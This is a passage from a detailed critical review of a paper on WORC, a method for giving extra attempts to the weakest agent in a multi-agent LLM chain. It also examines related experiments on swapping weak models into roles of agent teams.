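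Iyengar derives exact formulas for how much repeated attempts help when the judge is imperfect. Suppose a judge gives a high score to 90% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, then chooses at random among the highest-scoring. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, two attempts succeed 74.4% of the time and three succeed 79.3%, compared with 84% and 93.6% under a perfect judge. With more attempts, the success rate approaches a limit of 81.8%. This limit is the share of high-scoring attempts that are right, so it falls as the agent gets weaker. For an agent that is right 10% of the time, it is 25%. A second attempt still improves a chain more when it goes to the weaker agent, but a very weak agent remains unreliable no matter how many attempts it gets.

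With a good judge and a capable model, the losses can be small. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempt each of 500 software repair tasks eight times. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight was right on 79.0%. Their method for choosing among the eight solved 76.4%. Eight more attempts would have raised the 79.0% only to 79.2%. Most of the remaining failures were therefore on tasks the model didn't solve in any attempt, where a better judge couldn't have helped.

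The same researchers also found that giving the judge access to the code repository raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%, with another model's attempts held fixed. Similarly, in AgentChain, a judge that saw the original question would be more likely to notice that the problem understanding agent had misread the refund than a judge that saw only the agent's polished account of it.

VoteAgent may also have trouble telling attempts apart. On a set of mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that when a judge scored each attempt separately, ties for the top score rose from 56% to 93% of cases as the number of attempts grew. Comparing attempts in pairs worked better. VoteAgent scores attempts in a set, and the weak-link paper doesn't describe any pairwise comparison.

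Finally, WORC's attempts aren't independent, because later ones see earlier ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is shown a wrong draft before solving a problem. Across 11 models and 8 kinds of reasoning task, performance typically fell by 10–20%, and the new solutions resembled the wrong drafts in structure. Telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the worst affected models, fell from 52% to 18% on a set of competition problems. Its accuracy also declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers, whereas a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved.

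WORC is vulnerable to this effect because VoteAgent chooses only after the agent has finished all its attempts, so nothing removes a bad first attempt before the agent tries again. If an agent is right 60% of the time, but only 45% of the time after seeing a wrong attempt, at least one of two attempts will be right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if the attempts were independent. The loss in AgentChain could be smaller. Cheng and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, but their strongest models were affected much less, and correct drafts generally helped. However, seeing earlier attempts helps least for the weak agents WORC is meant to strengthen, since their first attempts are more likely to be wrong. Independent attempts would be the safer default, and a small experiment could compare the two approaches.

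### Do the weights identify the weak agent?

Bian and colleagues justify the weights by saying that at the optimum each one reflects its agent's marginal contribution, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, which is the rise in accuracy per unit of extra weight for agent *j*. But if the weights are optimal and none is at its limit, all the marginal contributions are equal.

The reason is simple. If a little more weight raised accuracy more for agent 1 than for agent 2, one could move some weight from agent 2 to agent 1 and improve the total, so the original weights weren't optimal. Formally, one adds the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

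*L* = *f*(*X*) − λ(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 1)

At an optimum, the derivative of *L* with respect to each weight, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ − λ, is zero, so ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ = λ for every agent.

For example, suppose *f* = 4 ln *x*₁ + 3 ln *x*₂ + 2 ln *x*₃ + ln *x*₄. If all weights are 0.25, the marginal contributions are 16, 12, 8 and 4. At the optimum, the weights are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and every marginal contribution is 10. These weights still contain information, because they are proportional to the coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1, but they don't measure what the paper says they measure.

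The exception is an agent at the minimum weight of 0.05. Its marginal contribution can be lower than the others' because the minimum stops the search from reducing its weight further, which would be a poor reason to give it the most attempts.

The argument also depends on the search finding the optimum, which is doubtful with ten examples. On the benchmarks that require an exact answer, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so most small changes in the weights don't change it. But if a system has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, its score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The best of five weight vectors with this same true accuracy would score 93% on average. The noise is smaller if the system reliably solves some questions and fails others, but ten examples are still too few to distinguish vectors whose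 true accuracies differ by two or three points.

Because accuracy provides so little information, the weights probably depend mostly on EvalAgent's scores. These rate the logic, accuracy and coherence of an agent's output, so they measure how good a step looks rather than how it affects the final answer. In the cinema example, sloppy notes from the data collection agent might score badly but do no harm, because the next agent also reads the question. A plan based on the wrong refund might lead to a wrong answer and still score well because it is clear and logical.

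Researchers who train models to score reasoning steps have dealt with the same problem. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's score should measure how much the step changes the chance of reaching a right final answer. A step that only restates the question can be correct without making progress. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality in a related way, as the probability that the final answer will be right given everything up to that point. Researchers can estimate either quantity by continuing from the step many times and checking the answers. EvalAgent only reads the step, which takes much less computation.

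Other work has found appearance to be a poor guide to whether an agent succeeded. *GAUGE* (2026) evaluated agents that carry out tasks for users in conversation, and 57.5% of the conversations that a panel rated satisfactory had failed the task. A judge that knew the rules and could see whether the agent had resolved the task did considerably better, so the panel's errors were partly due to limited information. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) also uses a judge's scores to improve a multi-agent system, but how closely those scores track success on individual tasks is, in its view, an open question.

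Bian and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence to support the weights. The first compares EvalAgent's ratings with those of human experts. They drew 100 outputs from AgentChain's runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 100 from its runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The samples included intermediate steps and final answers. EvalAgent rated each output from 1 to 5, and human experts then rated them on the same scale without seeing its scores. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 for GSM8K and 0.72 for HotpotQA. The version they used counts a four-point gap between ratings sixteen times as heavily as a one-point gap.

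That is good agreement, so EvalAgent's scores are unlikely to be arbitrary. But the experts rated the same qualities as EvalAgent, so they could share its mistake of rewarding a convincing plan that leads to a wrong answer. Bian and colleagues go too far when they conclude that EvalAgent captures the agents' "true marginal contributions". The result is also weak evidence of how well VoteAgent works, because VoteAgent has to distinguish several attempts at the same step on the same question, which is harder than telling good outputs from bad ones across a mixed sample. On software repair tasks, Iyengar found that a scoring model separated right from wrong attempts less well within a task than across all tasks together.

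Second, three different search algorithms ranked the agents similarly, although the weights varied. This suggests that the ranking isn't just a result of using one particular algorithm. But all three relied on EvalAgent, so they would share any bias in its scores and could agree on a wrong ranking. If EvalAgent tended to give terse notes low scores, for instance, all three would rate the data collection agent as weak.

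Premise 3 therefore has some support if it means that WORC can predict which agent's output a judge will rate lowest. The paper doesn't show that this agent does its own step worst, let alone that it is the limiting agent. Bian and colleagues could have run a better test by continuing the chain several times from each intermediate output among the 200 rated, then checking whether outputs with higher scores led to right answers more often.

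## What the paper's experiments show

WORC's weights would be useful, whatever they measure, if the agents with low weights gained the most from extra attempts. One of the paper's experiments tests something close to this, and WORC came out about two points ahead. Most of the others compare WORC with systems that made fewer attempts or probably ran on a different model, so they show little about weak agents.

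### The headline comparison

Bian and colleagues tested WORC on six benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (BIG-Bench Hard, logical reasoning), MMLU-CF (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) and LongBench (questions about long texts). WORC averaged 82.2%, compared with 77.4% for plain AgentChain, which runs each agent once. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, where the score rose from 75.1% to 83.2%, and smallest on MMLU-CF, where it rose from 70.3% to 71.7%.

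The comparison also includes seven methods by other researchers. The simplest is chain of thought, in which one model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It averaged 73.6%, and taking the most common of five such answers averaged 75.5%. The best of the seven, Atom of Thoughts (AoT), repeatedly breaks a question into smaller ones and uses their answers to restate it in a simpler form. AoT averaged 80.8%, 1.4 points behind WORC. About 70% of that gap comes from MATH and HotpotQA, and AoT is 0.1 points ahead on LongBench.

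This lead is not good evidence for WORC, because the two methods probably ran on different models. Bian and colleagues write that every method used GPT-4o. But all 42 scores they give for the rival methods exactly match scores that Teng, Yu and colleagues published fourteen months earlier in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Those scores came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. New runs would not have reproduced all 42 exactly, so Bian and colleagues almost certainly copied them. If AgentChain did run on GPT-4o, WORC had a better model than every method it beat.

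The comparison also leaves out the strongest version of AoT, in which a model picks the best answer from three runs. This version is the most similar to WORC, since both make repeated attempts and have a judge choose among them. Teng and colleagues report an average of 81.4% for it, with higher scores than WORC on BBH and LongBench. WORC's average is only 0.8 points higher, even though it appears to have used stronger models.

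The comparison with plain AgentChain avoids this problem, since both systems ran on GPT-4o. However, WORC makes more attempts, and the extra attempts might have helped no matter which agents received them. Testing whether the choice of agent matters requires comparing different ways of distributing the extra attempts.

### Where the extra attempts went

Bian and colleagues did this on AgentChain. One version gave every agent one extra attempt. Another always gave two extra attempts to each of the two lowest-ranked agents and none to the others. WORC set the quotas from its predicted weights. The table shows the scores in per cent, with plain AgentChain for comparison.

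| Extra attempts | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU-CF | HotpotQA | LongBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 92.4 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| One for every agent | 84.1 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 70.4 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Two for each of the two lowest-ranked | 85.3 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 67.5 | 80.9 |
| WORC's quotas | 87.0 | 95.9 | 86.9 | 71.7 | 83.2 | 68.4 | 82.2 |

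Spreading the extra attempts evenly across agents accounts for 2.6 of the 4.8 points that WORC gains over plain AgentChain, so a developer could have gotten more than half of the improvement without knowing which agent was weak. Targeting the weak agent adds the other 2.2 points, which is the paper's main evidence for premise 4, that extra attempts help more when the weak agent gets them.

The 2.2-point difference is probably not just noise. Bian and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but Teng and colleagues used 1,319 for GSM8K, 400 for LongBench and 1,000 for each of the other benchmarks. With tests of that size, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, or less if both systems answered the same questions. The fixed rule's 0.9-point lead over an even spread is therefore less certain. But the fixed rule was ahead on all six benchmarks,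 which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two were equally good and the benchmarks independent.

The 82.2% also comes from the best of the three search algorithms. With weights from either of the other two, WORC averages about 81.7%, which reduces the benefit of targeting to 1.7 points. Most of the difference is on HotpotQA, where the best algorithm scored 83.2% and the others 81.5%.

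A bigger problem is that the main text doesn't give WORC's budget *B*, the number of attempts it adds. The even spread and the fixed rule each add four. If *B* was also four, WORC's whole 2.2-point lead comes from dividing the same number of attempts better. If it was larger, part of the lead could come from the extra attempts. Only the even spread and the fixed rule are known to add the same number of attempts, and comparing them puts the value of targeting at 0.9 points.

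None of the versions tests the obvious control, "strong first", which would reverse the fixed rule by giving two extra attempts to each of the two highest-ranked agents. If that had also scored about 80.9%, the benefit would have come from concentrating the attempts, whichever agents got them. If it had scored well below 80.0%, the case for helping weak agents would be much stronger.

The fixed rule provides some indirect evidence. Compared with an even spread, it takes the extra attempt away from both strong agents and gives both weak agents a second one. This raised accuracy by 0.9 points, so the weak agents' second extra attempts helped more than the strong agents' first. If each further attempt by an agent helps less than the one before, and the gains from different agents roughly add up, then the reversed rule, "strong first", would score at least 0.9 points below an even spread, at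 about 79.1% or lower. The weak agents would lose their first extra attempt, which helps them more than a second, and the strong agents would gain only a second, which helps less than their first.

This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on a small difference and an assumption that could be wrong. AgentChain's agents see their earlier attempts, so a second attempt may repeat a mistake that a third corrects. Testing the guess would have added only one row to the table.

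Bian and colleagues also never replaced a single agent's model with a weaker or stronger one, so they don't know how much the final result depends on any one role. They don't report how often each agent did its own step correctly either, so readers can't check whether the lowest-ranked agents were the weak ones. The experiments therefore don't test premise 2, that the least reliable agent limits the team. They also don't compare the four agents with a single agent given the same amount of computation.

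### Conflicting scores for the same baseline

WORC's gain over plain AgentChain is uncertain, because the paper contains three incompatible sets of scores for AgentChain.

It averages 77.4% in the main results but 79.7% in the cost analysis, where it scores 83.9% on MATH instead of 81.0% and 79.4% on HotpotQA instead of 75.1%. Only the MMLU-CF score is the same in both. WORC averages 81.7% in the cost analysis, close to the average of the three search algorithms, so WORC's gain there is only 2.03 points instead of 4.8.

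For those two points, the average cost rises from 4.62 to 8.34, about 1.8 times as much. Bian and colleagues give no unit, so the figures could be money, time or the amount of text processed. LongBench makes up about two-thirds of both totals, but the ratio is similar on the other benchmarks, from about 1.7 on MMLU-CF and GSM8K to 1.9 on MATH. Bian and colleagues don't say in the main text whether these costs include the search for the weights.

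The third set comes from a stability test, in which Bian and colleagues ran both systems several times on MATH. They report that AgentChain scored between 75% and 80%, and WORC between 87% and 87.5%. Both 81.0% and 83.9% are above AgentChain's range. WORC's gain on MATH is therefore 2.8 points, 6.0 points or at least 7 points, depending on the part of the paper. WORC's range is supposed to show the average over the three search algorithms, but their MATH scores in the main tables average 86.7%, which is below that range.

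The paper doesn't explain these conflicts. The AgentChain in the cost analysis may already have made extra attempts, since its scores are close to those of the even spread. It averages 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for the even spread, and both score 84.2% on BBH. Assuming that every agent run costs the same and the judge costs nothing, if the baseline was the plain chain with four runs, WORC's cost of 1.8 times the baseline means about three extra runs, slightly fewer than the even spread had. If the baseline was the even spread with eight runs, WORC made about fourteen runs, ten more than the plain chain, and its 2.2-point advantage could be due to the larger budget alone. The published figures don't show which baseline was used.

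The stability claim has a similar weakness. Each main score comes with a plus-or-minus figure, and the average of these falls from 0.97 points for AgentChain to 0.32 for WORC. It isn't entirely clear what these figures measure. At one point Bian and colleagues describe them as showing consistency across search algorithms, but each row uses only one algorithm. If they measure differences between runs, WORC's figure of 0.2 on BBH would mean that its score typically varies by two questions in a thousand, which is surprisingly little for a system that depends on random sampling.

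A system that chooses among several attempts should vary less than one that accepts the first. The even spread and the fixed rule have no plus-or-minus figures, so there is no way to tell whether targeting made WORC more stable or any four extra attempts would have done the same.

Premise 4 still has support despite these problems, because its evidence comes from comparing ways to distribute extra attempts and doesn't use the disputed baseline. The comparison suggests that, in AgentChain, giving extra attempts to the roles WORC ranked lowest worked somewhat better than spreading them evenly. The benefit was about one point with an equal number of attempts, and perhaps two with WORC's finer division. The size of WORC's improvement over the plain chain is much less certain, because the paper reports average gains of both two and almost five points.

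### Other systems, tasks and models

Bian and colleagues also applied WORC to three existing multi-agent systems, which were MetaGPT, designed for programming; HIMA, designed for real-time strategy games; and MAS², which generates and configures its own team of agents. They used majority voting as a comparison. The table gives average scores on MATH, BBH and HotpotQA in per cent.

| System | Unmodified | Majority voting | WORC |
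|---|---|---|---|
| AgentChain | 79.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| MetaGPT | 80.9 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| HIMA | 82.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| MAS² | 83.3 | 84.7 | 86.3 |

The MetaGPT averages here are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages (81.0%, 82.7% and 85.0%) don't match them. The correction reduces WORC's lead over voting on MetaGPT from 2.3 points to 1.7, about the same as its lead on HIMA and MAS².

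WORC beats voting on every system and every benchmark, so its advantage isn't confined to AgentChain. But voting alone achieves about half of WORC's gain each time. The main text doesn't give the number of votes, so WORC may also have used more computation than voting. The paper doesn't report results for these three systems with attempts spread evenly across agents, so WORC's lead could come entirely from choosing between attempts at every step instead of only at the end, rather than from favouring weak agents.

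The tested systems were also more like AgentChain than the original versions are, because Bian and colleagues kept the basic architectures but rewrote the prompts in AgentChain's style to make the comparison fair. The results therefore show more about how WORC works with other arrangements of agents than about how it would work with MetaGPT as programmers use it.

Another experiment tested premise 3, that a system can predict the weak agent on a new task. Bian and colleagues trained the weight predictor on one benchmark and used it on another. After training on GSM8K, WORC scored 86.3% on MATH, compared with 87.0% in the main results. After training on MATH, it scored 95.6% on GSM8K, compared with 95.9%. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, where the score fell from 83.2% to 81.0% after training on LongBench. The average with transferred weights across the six benchmarks was 81.3%, which is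 0.9 points below the main results but 1.3 points above the even spread. Transferred weights also beat the even spread on each benchmark.

This is encouraging, although the tasks were fairly familiar. The paper paired each benchmark with a similar one: two sets of mathematics problems, two sets that combine information from several passages, and BBH with MMLU-CF. A harder test would be to train on school mathematics and predict the weak agent for questions about long documents.

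It is also unclear how much the neural network had to predict. If training on one benchmark gives it a single weight vector to learn from, it can return that vector for any later task. The experiment would then show that weights found on one benchmark also work on a similar one. Using the same weights on all six benchmarks would have been a useful control. If that had worked equally well, the same roles would be weak on all of them, and a developer could identify those roles once, without the predictor.

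Results from a weakened predictor suggest that wrong weights can do harm. WORC's reported average fell to 79.9% with only the embeddings in the task signature and to 80.0% with only the four statistics, no better than an even spread. On MMLU-CF, the two versions scored 69.5% and 67.6%, below the 70.3% of plain AgentChain with no extra attempts. These scores are hard to reconcile with the transfer experiment, where a predictor trained only on BBH scored 71.3% on MMLU-CF. If anything, one would expect a predictor not trained on a benchmark to do worse on it than one given only half of the task signature.

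Finally, Bian and colleagues ran WORC on three other models. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 85.3% over the six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 nano 82.1% and Qwen-Turbo 81.0%. These scores show that WORC runs on models other than GPT-4o, but not whether it improves their results, because there are no scores for plain AgentChain on the same models. A comparison of WORC's gains on a strong and a weak model would have been more useful, since better models might leave fewer errors for extra attempts to fix. There is a hint of this in the results for the four multi-agent systems, where the higher a system's unmodified score was, the less it gained from WORC.

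### How dated the setting is

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was nearly two years old when the paper appeared. By December 2026, some of the benchmarks in the paper were too easy for leading models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models had scored above 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark related to MMLU-CF, and scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, showed a similar pattern. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500 and had moved to harder tests.

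Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had largely lost the ability to separate the best models from one another. BBH, though old, was not among them. They also warn against treating small improvements within the noise as meaningful progress. That applies to GSM8K, where the fixed rule beats an even spread by 0.8 points and WORC beats the fixed rule by another 0.8. With 1,319 questions, each of these differences is about the size of its standard error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid.

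GPT-4o did not score near the maximum on most of these benchmarks, so their age doesn't invalidate the comparison between ways of allocating attempts. But it does make the size of the effect a poor guide to current systems. If a newer model solves almost every MATH problem on its first attempt, a weak role causes few errors for extra attempts to fix, so WORC's advantage on MATH would shrink towards zero even if the weak-link principle were correct.

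The problem could return on harder tasks, but the paper's experiments include none of the long tasks that developers now build multi-agent systems to do. Each question has a short answer that a program can compare with a reference. No agent has to edit files over several hours, or notice halfway through that an earlier decision was wrong. A weak agent might do more damage in such work because its mistakes have more steps to spread through, or less because a failed software test can expose a mistake in time for another agent to correct it.

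## Replacing one member of a software team with a weaker model

In May 2026 Xu and colleagues ran a test that the WORC paper lacks, replacing one agent's model at a time in a simulated software company. A weak model stopped the project when it was the engineer, but only made the result worse in any other role. This seems to be the most direct test of premise 2 so far. However, it uses one small task, and there is less evidence that weaknesses multiply than Xu and colleagues suggest.

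### The team and its task

The team is built on MetaGPT, one of the systems to which Bian and colleagues applied WORC. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) organized MetaGPT like a software company with five roles. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect designs the files and interfaces, and a project manager splits the design into tasks. An engineer then writes the code and a tester checks it.

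Work mostly passes down a chain from one agent to the next, with two exceptions. The first is that the tester and the engineer go back and forth. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes this loop as writing a test, running the code and debugging the errors. Xu and colleagues stopped it after five rounds. The second is that MetaGPT keeps documents in a shared pool, so an engineer can consult the requirements as well as the design and might notice something the architect left out.

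Xu and colleagues asked the team to write the game Snake. They measured completion by six equally weighted features and averaged about ten runs per team. The team built all six features when Alibaba's Qwen Plus filled all five roles. They then gave one role at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5-32B.

Xu and colleagues also tested ten models by having each one run all five members of a team. Among the teams that completed nothing, the weakest wrote a basic framework and gave up. Slightly better ones wrote a lot of code that didn't work, which Xu and colleagues call the "Sisyphus Predicament". The failing teams also divided the work very differently from the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the failures, but it could equally be a result of them, for example if bad code led to repeated debugging.

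### One weak member at a time

Xu and colleagues plot the effects of the swaps as bars and describe them in words:

| Weak member | Completion of the game | Cost and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None | Much code for the text processed, all of it useless |
| Architect | Significantly lower | Substantially higher cost |
| Product manager or project manager | Lower | Worse to varying degrees |
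| Tester | Lower | Lower cost, more code for the text processed |

When the engineer runs on a weak model, four agents on a stronger model achieve nothing. Upgrading those four from Qwen1.5-32B to Qwen Plus therefore wastes money unless the engineer is upgraded too. The Buckets Effect holds in this case. It also holds when all five agents run on the weak model, which is closer to AgentChain, where all the agents share a model.

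The other four swaps fit the Buckets Effect less well, because the damage depended on the role. But the same swap may not reduce skill equally in every role. Qwen1.5-32B may write a decent requirements document and still be unable to program the game. The experiment shows that a developer shouldn't use this model as the engineer. To identify the limiting agent, one would also need to know whether the engineer would matter most if every member got worse by the same amount, which the experiment doesn't show.

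The team could also add at most five percentage points, because the best model completed 95% of the game on its own. If a weak architect lowers completion by more than that, as seems likely from the description, the developer would do better to use one strong model alone.

### Why a weak tester saves money

A weak tester finds fewer faults, so it sends less work back to the engineer. The team spends less and delivers a worse game. Xu and colleagues call this an "inverse short-board effect", but it is an advantage only if the developer cares more about cost than missing features.

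A tester can also do harm by interfering with good work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier on software and data tasks, using operating-system permissions to stop any agent from doing another's job. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. In separate runs with mixed models, verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the work that failed the automatic tests and rejected under 19% of the work that passed.

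The verifier looks more useful when measured by pass rate. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs by six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. A submission passes only if every test succeeds, whereas a partial score gives credit for each successful test. A verifier could therefore raise the pass rate by catching the last fault in some submissions, while lowering the average partial score by making others worse. The two analyses also used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

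### Do the weaknesses multiply?

Xu and colleagues next weakened several members at once. They started with the product manager and added the architect, the project manager, the engineer and the tester, in that order. They found that the team generally did worse than its worst single weakness would suggest, and that its performance was close to the product of the separate effects:

*P*(team) = *P*(*m*₁) × *P*(*m*₂) × …

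Here *P*(*m*ᵢ) is the team's performance when only member *i* is weak, divided by its performance when every member is strong. Suppose a weak product manager alone reduces completion to 80% of the all-strong team's level, and a weak architect alone reduces it to 70%. With both weak, the formula predicts 56%, while the strict weakest-link view predicts 70%. A chain of agents with independent errors would follow this formula, because replacing one agent multiplies the chain's success rate by the new agent's success rate divided by the old one's.

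For completion, only two of the five configurations test the formula: the team with a weak product manager and architect, and the team with a weak project manager as well. The first of the five has a single weak member, so the prediction is the measured result. The last two include the weak engineer, whose factor is zero, so the formula and the minimum rule both predict zero. The amount of code per unit of text tests the formula in more configurations, because the engineer's factor isn't zero there, but useless code improves that score too.

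Xu and colleagues judge the fit by comparing points on a chart and don't test any other rule for how weaknesses combine. In the invented example, adding the two losses gives 50%, only six points below the product. If completion varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of ten runs would have a standard error of about six, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the two rules. Adding a third weak member would make them easier to tell apart. If a weak project manager alone also left completion at 80%, the product would be 45%, while adding the losses would give 30%.

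They report consistent results with other pairs of strong and weak models, which makes a fluke less likely. But Snake was also one of the tasks Hong and colleagues used to demonstrate MetaGPT in 2023, and MetaGPT scored 4 out of 4 on it. Snake is a short, familiar program, and the models are old by December 2026 standards.

Hong and colleagues' own results with missing roles, from just two tasks, look different. A team with an engineer, a product manager, an architect and a project manager scored 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 4 for how well the program ran. It scored 2.0 without the architect, 2.5 without the project manager, and 2.0 with both missing. Removing both was therefore no worse than removing the architect alone, which fits the minimum rule. The product rule would give 1.25. The scale is coarse, and removing an agent isn't the same as weakening it, so this only hints that the product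 rule may not hold even for MetaGPT.

A larger experiment with recent models gives mixed results. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested many pairings of one model that wrote a plan and another that wrote the program. They used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench, and each planner wrote three plans per problem. Every coder received the same plans, so differences between coders don't come from some getting better plans.

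The table uses their scores to check the product rule. The strong pair is GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the weaker planner is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the numbers are percentages of problems solved. The last column is calculated from the three scores in which at least one role is strong.

| Benchmark and weaker coder | Strong pair | Weaker planner only | Weaker coder only | Both weaker | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
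| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.9 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B | 66.9 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Code2Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.2 | 36.6 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| Code2Bench, Qwen3-4B | 41.2 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 |

The rule's prediction is within about two points of the actual score in three rows but 14 points too high in the first. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaces DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, the predictions are 14 and 8 points too high on LiveCodeBench and within two points on Code2Bench. Code2Bench is a poor test of the rule, though, because its scores differ so little. The lower of the two single-swap scores predicts the result there slightly better than the product does.

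On LiveCodeBench, two weak members together hurt performance more than their separate effects imply. A strong model in one role seems to make up for weakness in the other. This makes sense because the coder reads the original problem as well as the plan, so a strong coder can ignore a bad plan, while a weak coder has less to work out when the plan is good. With 175 problems, chance could account for several points of the gap, but probably not for all 14.

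### Can strong colleagues make up for a weak one?

Xu and colleagues conclude that when a weak member is hard to improve, strengthening the others may partly compensate. This contradicts the strict weakest-link view, under which improving the other members is useless. Their results support the conclusion for the product manager, architect and project manager. If all three are weak, for example, upgrading two of them helps even though the third stays weak.

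But this compensation is modest. Under the product rule, better colleagues raise the team's result without repairing any of the weak member's mistakes. If the weak member's factor is 70%, the team achieves at most 70% of what it would with a strong member in that role. If the factor is zero, as it was for the engineer, the team's result is zero however good the others are.

In a stronger result from Wang, Sun and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 25.0% of LiveCodeBench problems when it coded from its own plans and 50.1% when it coded from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same change raised its Code2Bench score from 22.6% to 34.6%. Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, gained less on LiveCodeBench, from 17.1% to 26.1%.

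So a better planner can raise a weak coder's success rate by doing the difficult thinking and leaving the coder an easier step. A developer who tested the coder only with its own plans would underestimate how much a better planner could help. The coder still matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems from its own plans, 17 percentage points more than Qwen3-4B did with the same plans.

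### Three models in three positions

An earlier experiment moved models between roles instead of weakening one role at a time. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, executor and critic. (One passage names Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4.) Barrak tested eight of the 27 possible assignments on 263 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval (school and university exams), 127 from PythonIO (programming) and 283 from LogiQA (logic).

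The planner answers the question, the executor answers it again after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic gives the final answer after seeing both. Because each agent attempts the whole task, a later agent can still answer correctly without understanding what went wrong earlier, which is much harder for an engineer who receives a bad design.

Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence. The planner's first answer was wrong this often:

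| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

The differences are large, but the way Barrak assigns blame favours the conclusion. If all three agents get a question wrong, Barrak blames the planner because it answered first, even if the other two would have failed without it.

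The effect on the final answers was smaller. When GPT-4o planned, Claude executed and Gemini criticised, the team got 90.9% of AGIEval right, although GPT-4o's first answers were right only about 60% of the time. Reversing the order, so that Gemini, the strongest model, went first and GPT-4o last, raised the score by 1.5 points to 92.4%. The difference was 3.2 points on LogiQA, and on PythonIO both orders scored 99.2%.

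Only four pairs of teams differ in a single position, and they don't make the planner stand out:

- **AGIEval:** Replacing Gemini with Claude as planner cost 3.0 points, when Gemini held the other two positions. Replacing Claude with GPT-4o as executor in an all-Claude team also cost 3.0 points. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o as critic in an all-Gemini team cost 1.1.
- **PythonIO:** Each single change moved the score by just one question.
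- **LogiQA:** Replacing Gemini with Claude cost 1.8 points in the planner's position and 1.8 in the executor's. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o as critic gained one question. (Barrak prints two scores for the team with GPT-4o as critic, 82.28% and 85.51%. These comparisons use the second, since no whole number of correct answers out of 283 gives the first.)

Barrak did not test the most informative team, which would have had GPT-4o as the planner and Gemini in the other two positions. It would have shown how much the weakest planner hurts an otherwise strong team.

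Barrak also counted how often the later agents repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, as a share of all the answers they handled:

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor spoiled | Critic repaired | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

Barrak describes these rates as totals across all the experiments, but they appear to cover only AGIEval. Each matches a whole number of AGIEval answers, and some don't match any whole number of answers for the three benchmarks combined.

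Repairs outnumbered spoiled answers in every position. Claude looks like by far the best executor, partly because it had more wrong answers to repair. It followed GPT-4o in one of its three teams, while Gemini never followed GPT-4o. Going by the planners' average error rates, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received as executor, and Gemini about one in seven. That comparison is still unfair to Gemini, because the questions a good planner gets wrong are probably harder.

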